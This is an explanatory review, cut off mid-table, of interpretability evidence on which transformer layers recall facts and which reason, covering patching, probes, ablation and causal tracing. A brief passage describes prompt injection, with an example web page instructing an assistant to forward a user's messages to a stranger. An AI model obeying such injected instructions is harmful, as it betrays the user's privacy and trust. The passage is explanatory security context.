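# Where transformer language models retrieve and where they reason: the evidence by layer

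## What do retrieval and reasoning mean inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The GPT, Gemini and Claude families are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

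In the literature, "retrieval" refers to at least three different operations, and "reasoning" can happen inside the model's layers or in the text it writes. These distinctions matter when testing the common claim that the lower layers, those near the input, retrieve facts and the upper layers reason with them.

### One token's path through the layers

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In a widely used description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each token position then has a residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. The stream does no computing itself, but each layer adds its output to it, so at any layer it is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of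 all earlier layers.

A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head at the position of "is" compares the vector there with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream at "is". Only heads move information between positions, so the stream at "is" contains no information about France until a head moves some there.

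The feed-forward block, or MLP, transforms each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential interpretation of this step that Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. In this interpretation, the first matrix acts as a set of pattern detectors and the second holds the content that each detector adds when its pattern appears, so the block works much like a memory with keys and values. This is one reason researchers look for stored facts in the feed-forward blocks.

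Let h(l) be the vector that enters layer l at one position, with l counted from 0 at the input. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, write the work of one layer as

h(l+1) = h(l) + Attn(h(l)) + MLP(h(l))

This is a simplification. In the formula both parts work on the same input, side by side, whereas in the layer that Ferrando and colleagues describe the attention part comes first and the feed-forward block receives the updated vector:

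m(l) = h(l) + Attn(h(l))

h(l+1) = m(l) + MLP(m(l))

A single layer can therefore bring information about France to the position of "is" and then transform it. Both versions also leave out the earlier positions that the attention heads read from and the normalisation that rescales the vector before each part.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model then draws the next token according to these probabilities, in this case most likely "Paris".

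Layer numbers mean little unless you know how many layers the model has. Qwen2.5-7B, which Fartale and colleagues examined, has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Layer 20 is about seven tenths of the way up that model but a fifth of the way up GPT-3. Papers also count layers differently. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the attention part and the feed-forward part of each "block" as separate layers, so the same model has twice as many.

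Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the residual stream until a later layer removes it, which complicates any search for where a model retrieves or reasons. If layer 12 adds a fact that no other component uses before layer 22, an experimenter could defend either layer as the place where the model "retrieves" the fact.

### Three operations called retrieval

The first operation is recall, in which the model produces a fact stored in its weights during training. "What is the capital of France?" is a recall question because the prompt does not contain the answer. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) uses the term "parametric knowledge" for such facts, after the parameters, or weights, that hold them.

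In-context retrieval means finding and copying information that is in the prompt. For example, if a passage gives a reservoir's capacity as 412 million litres and the user asks for the capacity, the model only has to move the number from one position to another, which attention heads do. It needs no stored knowledge of the reservoir. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that the heads that do this copying change from step to step rather than forming one small, fixed set. They hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long, irrelevant document, and counted a head as retrieving at a given step if the token it weighted most was inside the needle and was also the token the model produced next. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, about 13 met this condition at an average step, but 238 met it at one step or another. Switching off the heads that were active at each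 step damaged the copying far more than switching off an equal number of the heads that retrieve most often overall.

The third operation takes place outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program selects documents from a database or the web and adds them to the prompt. The model's layers take no part in this search, so the question of which layers do the retrieving applies only once the model reads the documents, and the task is then in-context retrieval.

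Fetched documents also create a security problem. In a prompt injection attack, the data a model receives, such as a web page or an e-mail, contains text that acts as an instruction to the model. For example, a page that a user wants summarised might include an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger, and the attack succeeds if the assistant follows it.

Papers divide these categories differently. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules* contrasts parametric knowledge with "contextual knowledge", and its contextual tasks include finding a passkey in a text, judging the sentiment of film reviews and solving school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. Most other authors would call the mathematics problems reasoning. A result that combines these tasks covers both copying and calculation, so readers cannot assume it holds for either one alone.

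### Reasoning as a matter of degree

Reasoning here means deriving an answer by combining or transforming information in one or more intermediate steps. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning from retrieval by the amount of such transformation. Suppose a timetable lists a train that leaves at 14:20 and takes 2 hours and 50 minutes, and a passenger asks a model when it arrives. The answer, 17:10, is not in the timetable, so the model has to find two numbers, add them and carry the minutes over the hour.

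If the timetable also printed arrival times, the model could answer the same question by lookup. If the question and its answer had appeared together many times in the training data, the model might recall 17:10. The wording of a question therefore does not determine which operation a model performs.

Most real questions also need several operations. If the train in the example were a flight from London to New York and the question asked for the local arrival time, the model would have to copy the departure time from the prompt, recall the time difference from its weights and do the sum. Benchmarks labelled "knowledge" and "reasoning" therefore differ by degree, and individual items may fit their label poorly. For example, Fartale and colleagues compare recall questions about capitals with questions meant to require two steps. One of the two-step questions states that Paris is the capital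 of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model could answer correctly by copying "Europe" from the prompt, and it could probably also recall the continent without the two premises.

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) quantify the continuum in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*. They gave 15 models the multiple-choice exam MMLU twice, telling them to answer immediately in one run and to reason in writing first in the other. They use the difference in accuracy to measure what reasoning contributes. Averaged over the models, written reasoning raised accuracy by 19.0 percentage points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It lowered accuracy by 3.0 points in political science, 1.4 in history and 0.2 in engineering, although most people would consider engineering a reasoning subject.

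Each of these figures is gains minus losses. Over the whole exam, written reasoning gained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 11.8 points by correcting wrong answers and lost it 7.7 points by changing right answers to wrong ones. A subject's figure can therefore be near zero even when reasoning changed many answers, some of them for the worse.

### One pass or many

A forward pass is one run through the whole stack of layers, from the input vectors to the probabilities for the next token. The number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another within a pass, and a longer prompt does not raise that limit. A model can perform more operations in sequence by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, because it appends each token it produces to the text and runs the stack again for the next one. If a 28-layer model writes 200 tokens of intermediate steps, it runs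 5,600 layers in sequence.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) stress in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a standard transformer can send information from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text it writes. Inside the network, information passes from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier positions to later ones. A result that first appears at layer 20 can reach layer 3 only if the model writes it as a token, which the model then processes from the first layer.

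Experiments by He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, show how much this route matters. They trained small transformers on a task equivalent to tracking which of 60 possible orientations an object is in after a series of rotations. Models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved sequences of all lengths up to 128 rotations. When He and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, the level of guessing (1 in 60). Without written steps, models could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

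The same intervention on existing models shows a similar dependence. Erasing the written reasoning of four open models lowered their scores by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder contest. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the MATH-500 problems. Some of those answers may come from memory, but He and colleagues drew the sequences in the rotation task at random, so its results leave little doubt that a single pass can carry out many steps.

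An immediate answer can involve reasoning within a forward pass, which weakens Yang and colleagues' method of attributing everything a model gets right in an immediate answer to knowledge retrieval. A short answer can also take more than one pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) acknowledges that its own design, which lets a model write up to 32 tokens, allows up to 32 passes.

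Written reasoning makes it harder to say which layers do the reasoning, because a model uses every layer to produce each written step. The lower layers take part in the last step of a proof just as they took part in reading the question. A claim that reasoning "sits" in the upper layers therefore has to mean something narrower, for instance that the upper layers combine information within each forward pass.

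Results also depend on the token position at which an experimenter measures. When He and colleagues kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's working on AIME problems, the model answered 33% of the problems correctly, and the retained half already contained the answer in 38% of cases. With three quarters of the working, the figures were 60% and 68%. By the time the model states its final answer, it appears mostly to be copying a result from its own text, so measurements at that token would capture in-context retrieval, even though the benchmark is labelled "reasoning".

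The third difficulty is that damage to a model can hurt long answers more than short ones. Suppose that disabling a layer introduces an independent 1% chance of a fatal error at each token. A one-token answer would avoid a fatal error 99% of the time, but a 200-token chain would do so only about 13% of the time. The mathematics score would fall sharply while the recall score barely changed, even though the layer had no special connection with reasoning.

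### The common claim as a hypothesis

Yang and colleagues make the claim with little hedging: "Knowledge primarily resides in lower network layers, while reasoning operates in higher layers". Fartale and colleagues describe a similar picture as background to their work but add that direct validation of the mechanism is still limited.

Other work places reasoning in the middle layers. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) also assigns fact storage and recall to the shallow layers, but it assigns multi-step reasoning to the intermediate ones. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds the strongest evidence of abstract reasoning in the middle of the stack, where token-level information turns into compact representations of rules, while the layers on either side mainly preserve and route information. Part of the disagreement may be verbal, since layer 16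 of 28 is "higher" in a two-way division and "middle" in a three-way one. But if the top layers mostly pass results along, the simple claim that higher layers reason is wrong about them.

The hypothesis that lower layers recall facts and upper layers reason makes two separate predictions. Interfering with the lower layers should harm recall more than reasoning, and interfering with the upper layers should do the reverse. A fair test has to specify whether the model recalls its facts or reads them in the prompt, and whether it reasons within one forward pass or over many generated tokens.

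## How do researchers tie an ability to a layer?

Both predictions are about what happens when researchers interfere with a layer, but much of the evidence for a division between lower and upper layers comes from studies that only observe the model. Observation can show that a layer's state differs between recall prompts and reasoning prompts, or that it contains a particular piece of information. To find out whether the model depends on the layer, researchers have to change something in that layer and check whether the model's answers change.

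### Attention entropy and sparsity

The simplest studies compute summary statistics for each layer while the model processes a prompt. One of these, attention entropy, measures how widely a head spreads its attention. If the head gives weight p(j) to position j, and its weights sum to 1, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(j) ln p(j)

A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.25 + 3 × 0.23, or about 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The maximum for n tokens is ln n, when the head weights them all equally. This is 1.39 nats for four tokens and 4.61 for a hundred.

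Longer prompts can therefore score higher simply because they are longer. Suppose a head still puts 0.7 of its weight on one token but spreads the other 0.3 evenly over 99 tokens instead of three. Its entropy rises to 1.99 nats, although it singles out one token just as strongly. Dividing by the maximum possible entropy does not fix this, because the short prompt then scores 0.68 and the long one 0.43, which reverses the order. Comparing prompts of equal length is safer.

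Fartale and colleagues did not have that safeguard. They labelled the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B using six statistics, including entropy, whose maximum rises with the length of the question. "What is the capital of France?" contains 7 words and punctuation marks, and their two-step question about Paris contains 19. If each were one token, the maximum entropy would be 1.95 nats for the first question and 2.94 for the second. The researchers compared 30 recall questions with 30 reasoning questions and called a layer specialised if several statistics differed significantly and by more than half a standard deviation. All 28 layers met this standard. The labels of 18 layers also stayed the same in at least four of five subsets of the data. But every subset contained the same two kinds of question, so a difference in length or wording would recur as reliably as a difference in computation.

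Wang and colleagues average the attention weights of all the heads in a layer before they compute the entropy, so a high value can come from unfocused heads or from focused heads that attend to different tokens. If each of the 28 heads in a layer of Qwen2.5-7B put all its weight on a different token, every head would have an entropy of 0, but the averaged weights would have an entropy of ln 28, or 3.33 nats.

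Activation sparsity is the share of numbers in a layer's state that are close to zero. For a vector u with d entries, Wang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.01:

S = (number of entries with |u(r)| < 0.01) / d

The paper's formula counts entries of the vector that leaves the layer, but a caption in the paper describes the measure as near-zero activations in the feed-forward block, which is a different quantity. A fixed threshold also makes the result depend on scale. If every entry doubled, fewer would fall below 0.01, though the pattern had not changed.

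Wang and colleagues tested whether their sparsity figures depended on prompt length or on the prompt's last token. Adjusting for prompt length barely changed the ranking of 24 benchmarks by sparsity in layers 0 to 3. The adjusted and original rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order. When they appended "Answer:" to every prompt, so that all prompts ended in the same token, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.37. Much of the apparent difference between benchmarks had therefore come from the last token, where they measured sparsity. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly in sparsity with or without the added word, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about the two abilities from lower-layer sparsity alone.

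### Similarity between two sets of states

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two sets of states arrange the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed it for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and found that it could match representations in networks trained from different random starting values.

To compute it, an experimenter runs n inputs under two conditions and stores a layer's states as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. After subtracting the mean of each column, she multiplies each matrix by its own transpose:

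K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

Entry (i, j) of K measures how similar inputs i and j are in the first condition, and L does the same for the other condition. The score is

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two conditions arrange the inputs in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. If each state were a single number, CKA would equal the squared correlation.

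Yang and colleagues used this score to compare each layer's states at the question's tokens under their two instructions, to answer immediately or to reason in writing first. In Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, the scores stayed level in the lower layers and declined in the higher ones. They infer that both modes share knowledge retrieval in the lower layers and that written reasoning adds a process in the higher ones.

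The curve may have a simpler explanation. The question's tokens enter the first layer as the same vectors in both conditions, and only attention can bring in information from the differing instructions before them. The states therefore start out alike and can diverge further at each layer. Comparing instructions to answer in French with instructions to answer in German might produce a similar curve, but Yang and colleagues report no such comparison. Their measurement also covers only the reading of the question, before the model has written any reasoning.

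CKA can also overstate similarity when there are too few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that the standard version approaches 1 for unrelated random data when each state contains many more numbers than there are inputs. For two sets of N random states with P numbers each, an approximation they cite simplifies to P / (P + N + 1). With 4,096 numbers per state, 100 inputs give a score of 0.98 and 10,000 inputs give 0.29, although the true similarity is zero in both cases. A corrected version, debiased CKA, removes this bias.

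Murphy and colleagues also compared image-recognition networks with recordings of brain activity. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images, standard CKA remained high, while the debiased score fell to zero. They recommend that every study include random and shuffled data as controls. Yang and colleagues give the formula for standard CKA. Its bias does not readily explain a decline with depth, since all layers of a model have the same width, but it makes a high score weak evidence of shared processing.

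A low CKA score doesn't show that a network's behavior has changed, either. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) altered the CKA values of networks without substantially changing what the networks did.

### Linear probes

CKA compares whole states, whereas a linear probe tests for one specific piece of information. Researchers record a layer's state h for many prompts and a label for each, such as the letter of the correct option. They then fit a matrix W and a vector b so that softmax(Wh + b) predicts the label, and test the fit on held-out prompts. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy by depth. If the probe is more accurate than always guessing the most common label, a weighted sum of the state's entries can recover the information.

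Wang and colleagues trained probes to predict the correct option from the state at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe beat the most-common-label baseline by 69 percentage points on the science questions of SciQ and by 22 on the biomedical questions of BioMixQA. The margin was 18 points on LogiQA, a logic benchmark, and 11 on MathQA. In the Llama and OLMo models they tested, the probes for LogiQA and MathQA stayed close to the baseline throughout. The two groups of benchmarks used different prompt templates, so Wang and colleagues ran all four benchmarks under both, and the contrast remained.

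On the knowledge benchmarks, accuracy rose through the middle and late layers, but recall may happen earlier. The probe predicted an option letter, which the model can determine only after it has retrieved the relevant fact and matched it to an option. The low scores on the reasoning benchmarks are also ambiguous. The answer might be present at another token or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract, or the model might not have computed it yet because it needs to write out steps first.

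A high score can mislead because a powerful probe can memorise quirks of its training data and learn a mapping that the model does not implement (*Internal Planning in Language Models*, 2025). Many researchers therefore use only linear probes, but these also need controls. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, sets a strict standard for saying that a state encodes an answer. The probe must recover the answer that the evidence in the prompt supports, and must give the opposite answer when a minimal change to the prompt reverses the evidence. Two control probes of the same form, a sham and a random direction, must stay at chance level.

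### Ablation

Ablation supports a stronger kind of claim because it changes the model. The experimenter disables a head, a feed-forward block or a whole layer and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. Different ways of disabling a component can give different results.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts. Skipping a layer leaves the residual stream unchanged, so h(l+1) = h(l). This is equivalent to zeroing the contributions of both the layer's attention and feed-forward parts.

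Suppose one number in a head's output lies between 4.8 and 5.2 on every prompt. During training, the later layers have adjusted to a value near 5. Zero ablation replaces the number with 0, which is far outside that range, so the model may fail for that reason alone, even if it did not need the small variations. Mean ablation sets the number to about 5 and removes only the variation, so it can miss a contribution that is the same on every prompt. The result also depends on which prompts are averaged, because an average over recall prompts alone preserves whatever those prompts have in common.

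Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, note that ablating (disabling) a component can push a model outside the range of internal states that occurred in training. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the model needs something about the component's normal output, but not that the component performs the task. For example, they note that the first feed-forward block of GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. Disabling it would harm both recall and reasoning, but that would not show that both abilities reside there. A component can also matter even if removing it does little harm, because later layers sometimes compensate for the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

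### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal state with one from another run of the same model, rather than with an artificial value. Zhang and Nanda illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first, the clean prompt, and stores the internal states. She runs the second, the corrupted prompt, and records the output. She then reruns the corrupted prompt, replacing one component's output with its stored value from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component's output carries information that matters for the answer.

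A common measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", before softmax. The recovery score expresses the effect of the patch as a share of the gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5, so the patch restored half of the lost preference for "Paris". If another patch moved the difference to −3, its recovery would be −1/6, so the patched component lowers the preference for "Paris".

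Zhang and Nanda found that details of the procedure can change its results. Some experimenters corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens instead of replacing the tokens. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise produced a clear peak for factual recall in the feed-forward blocks around layer 16. The peak was much weaker when Zhang and Nanda replaced the prompt's subject, such as a landmark, with another. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

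Some researchers suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings instead of only removing information. They tested this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". On intact sentences, the heads that copy the name gave 58% of their attention to the correct one. With noise on the second "John", they gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring the heads that normally steer these name-copying heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference between the two names, but it recovered all of it when the researchers had swapped the name instead of adding noise.

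The result of patching also depends on how researchers measure its effect. One head in the same model lowers the score of the correct name. In the corrupted runs, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so a patch could reduce it by at most 0.03 on average, and a search based on probability missed the head. A search based on the logit difference, which has no lower limit, found it.

Researchers also commonly patch several adjacent layers at once. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. A peak from a five-layer window therefore applies to the five layers together. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible, measuring the logit difference, and patching single layers before trying windows. Their experiments cover models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the size of these discrepancies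 in larger models remains unknown.

Patching can detect only information that differs between the two prompts. If an experimenter changes 23 + 45 to 23 + 46, a component that identifies the task as addition has the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model relies heavily on it. Zhang and Nanda saw a related effect. They missed most of the heads that copy the name when they changed the second "John", but nearly all their methods found these heads when they changed the first two names.

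How to interpret a patching result also depends on whether the experimenter patches one component's output or the whole residual stream. Fartale and colleagues define the patching effect for the full state h(l), which contains the contributions of all earlier layers. A large effect at layer 20 therefore shows that the necessary information is present by that layer, but any earlier layer could have supplied it.

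### Double dissociation and its controls

To argue that two abilities rely on different layers, an experimenter needs to disable two sets of layers, one at a time, and test both abilities after each change. The invented figures below show results that would support the common claim for a 28-layer model.

| Invented data: fall in accuracy | Recall questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 4–7 disabled | 40 points | 3 points |
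| Layers 20–23 disabled | 2 points | 35 points |

This is a double dissociation. The lower row alone would be weak evidence, since reasoning questions might be more fragile, for instance because they require longer answers. But in the upper row recall collapses while reasoning barely suffers, which rules out that explanation. Fartale and colleagues report a similar pattern in their abstract, with losses of up to 15% in the targeted ability only, but in their conclusion they call the ablation evidence inconclusive.

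Real results are often less clear, and a fall in both scores is hard to interpret when the reasoning task itself needs recall. For example, to answer "On which continent is the country whose capital is Nairobi?", the model has to recall that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya, recall that Kenya is in Africa, and connect the two facts. If it recalls each fact with a probability of 0.9 and connects them correctly with a probability of 0.95, all independently, it answers 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%, of such questions correctly.

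Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of recalling a fact from 0.9 to 0.6 but leaves the probability of connecting two facts at 0.95. Accuracy on the two-step questions falls from 77% to 34% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95). Two-step accuracy has dropped 43 points and recall only 30, so the disabled layers appear to matter more for reasoning, even though the ablation damaged only recall. To separate the two, an experimenter can state the facts in the prompt, which replaces recall with in-context retrieval, or count only the questions whose individual facts the damaged model still knows.

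Both scores may also fall because the ablation damaged the model in general, perhaps so badly that it no longer writes a readable answer. The control for this is a random ablation of equal size. If disabling 30 selected heads lowers the score on reasoning questions by 20 points, and disabling 30 random heads from the same layers lowers it by 18 points on average, the selection explains very little of the loss. The random heads should come from the same layers because some layers, like the first one in GPT-2, matter for every task. The experimenter should also repeat the random draw many times, since a single draw may include an important head or none.

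### Information that is readable but unused

Probes and interventions often give different results for the same layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) attributes this to a well-established limit of probing, which measures whether information is available in a state, not whether the model uses it. The distinction also matters for prompt injection, because detecting an injected instruction is different from controlling whether the model complies with it.

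*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows the difference in small models that process nested brackets. To close a sequence such as "( [" correctly, a model has to identify which open bracket came last. Probes could decode this from the model's states, along with how deeply the brackets were nested and how far apart they were in the nested structure. Removing the directions in the residual stream that encoded depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the last open bracket made performance collapse. These are different kinds of intervention, so the sizes of their effects are not strictly comparable, but the model evidently relied little on the depth and distance that the probes found.

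*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) used random controls and reached a similar conclusion, although it examines recurrent networks for puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes rather than standard language models. Probes recovered many features of the puzzles from the networks' states, but removing the directions the probes identified did about as much damage as removing random ones.

Language models also give wrong answers when the right one is readable inside them. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the cases the model got wrong, 37 times the rate of guessing. *Causal Tongue-Tie* measures this gap as a probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's own answers to the same questions.

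Such gaps can arise because the probe and the model's final matrix use different directions of the same vector. For example, if the answer affected only the second entry of a state and the final matrix gave weight only to the first, a probe could find the answer but the output would not reflect it. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) documents such a case during the training of the language model Pythia-6.9B, whose states distinguished singular from plural subjects before its output did.

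A probe and an intervention together can support a stronger claim. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave a language model sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose visible symbols depend on a hidden state. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track how probable each hidden state is. Probes could read these probabilities almost perfectly from layer 1 onward. The experimenters then patched only the part of the language model's internal state that the probe had identified, and the model's predictions shifted accordingly, which shows that this information can affect the output.

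Even this does not show that the model uses the probabilities at layer 1, because the residual stream may only be carrying them to a later layer. To find where the model uses a piece of information, an experimenter can erase it from the stream after each layer in turn. If layer 12 adds a fact and only layer 22 uses it, erasing the fact after any layer from 12 to 21 would spoil the answer, while erasing it after layer 22 would do little harm.

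## At what depth does a model retrieve facts and passages?

The claim that lower layers retrieve facts rests largely on experiments with GPT-2 XL (48 layers, released in 2019) and GPT-J (28 layers). Both models are small and old by today's standards, but researchers have since repeated parts of the work on newer ones. Separate research on in-context retrieval focuses on attention heads that copy text from the prompt.

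### Feed-forward blocks as memories

The interpretation of feed-forward blocks as memories comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which appeared at a conference the following year. Leaving out constants, a block that receives the vector x computes

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ) V

Each row of K is a key, the corresponding row of V is its value, and f sets negative numbers to zero. The output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly x matches its key. If only keys 3 and 8 match, with weights of 0.2 and 1.5, the output is 0.2 v(3) + 1.5 v(8).

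To find out what the keys detect, Geva and colleagues sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys. One key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to passages about television shows. Surface patterns such as a shared last word dominated the first nine layers, while shared topics were more common in the last seven.

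The researchers also multiplied each value by the model's final matrix to predict the next token. In the first ten layers, the predicted token almost never matched the token that followed the passage that most strongly activated the key. In later layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. The values in the first ten layers may still contain information in a form that this multiplication does not reveal.

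This evidence does not show that lower layers store facts. The keys detect features of text, the experimenters did not disable any keys to test whether the model lost facts, and the entries that look most like lookups are in the upper layers. A block also rarely returns a single entry. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes knowledge retrieval as only "one interpretation" of the block.

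### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for facts by intervening in the model. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching in which the clean and corrupted runs use the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", before they enter the first layer. In the restored run, they add the noise again but reset one state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value.

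The effect of the restored state is the change in the probability of the correct answer, "Seattle":

effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Meng and colleagues applied this to 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring the state at the subject's last token had the largest effect at layer 15, about a third of the way up the model. It raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, almost half of what the noise had removed, although a figure in the paper's appendix implies a gain of only about 6.5 points. Restoring states near the top of the model at the prompt's last token also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model's answer is computed from those states.

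The researchers then restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the subject's last token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the prompt's last token, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked around layer 32.

To find out which layers supplied the fact, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state but held the feed-forward blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the state at the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring it at higher layers worked about as well as before. This suggests that the subject's state does not yet contain the fact in the lowest layers, and that the feed-forward blocks between those layers and the higher ones add it.

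The evidence for the peak is weaker than it looks, because the experiment uses noise and multi-layer windows, both of which Zhang and Nanda found to inflate such peaks. The averages also hide variation between facts. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive state was at "Windows", the first word of the subject, not the last.

### From subject to answer in three steps

Causal tracing locates the fact at the subject's last token, but the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how the information gets there. It used about 1,200 prompts for each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly continued with "Apple".

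In the first step, the model adds related information to the state at the subject's last token. The researchers converted this state into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50 occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose with depth to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks reduced this share by about 88%, whereas zeroing the attention parts reduced it by less than 30%.

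Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the prompt's last token. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers blocked attention from that token to selected earlier ones, nine adjacent layers at a time. Blocking attention to non-subject tokens lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%. This second effect peaked at higher layers, so the relation arrives before the information about the subject.

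In the last step, attention extracts the answer from the enriched subject. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, at least one layer's attention output had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward blocks. When attention extracted the answer, the answer ranked on average only about 1,000th in the subject's state, so the heads were selecting one property among many.

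Some heads also seem to store facts themselves. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, a head's weights alone linked the subject to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads, mostly between layers 24 and 45.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that reading early states through the final matrix is only an approximation, so part of the rise in related tokens may come from the method. But the attention-blocking experiment does not use that matrix, and it also shows that recall needs the upper half of the model. Even a one-word answer about who owns Beats Music depends on feed-forward blocks in the lower layers and attention heads well above the middle. Disabling upper layers should therefore harm recall too, which makes the double dissociation that the common claim predicts harder to obtain.

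### Recall in newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. They used 100 facts that each model knew and corrupted the subject with noise, as Meng and colleagues had.

In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had a large effect. The researchers then held the layer with the most concentrated effect to its corrupted output, and this test gave a different result:

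| Model | Loss of effect with attention held | Loss of effect with feed-forward held |
|---|---|---|
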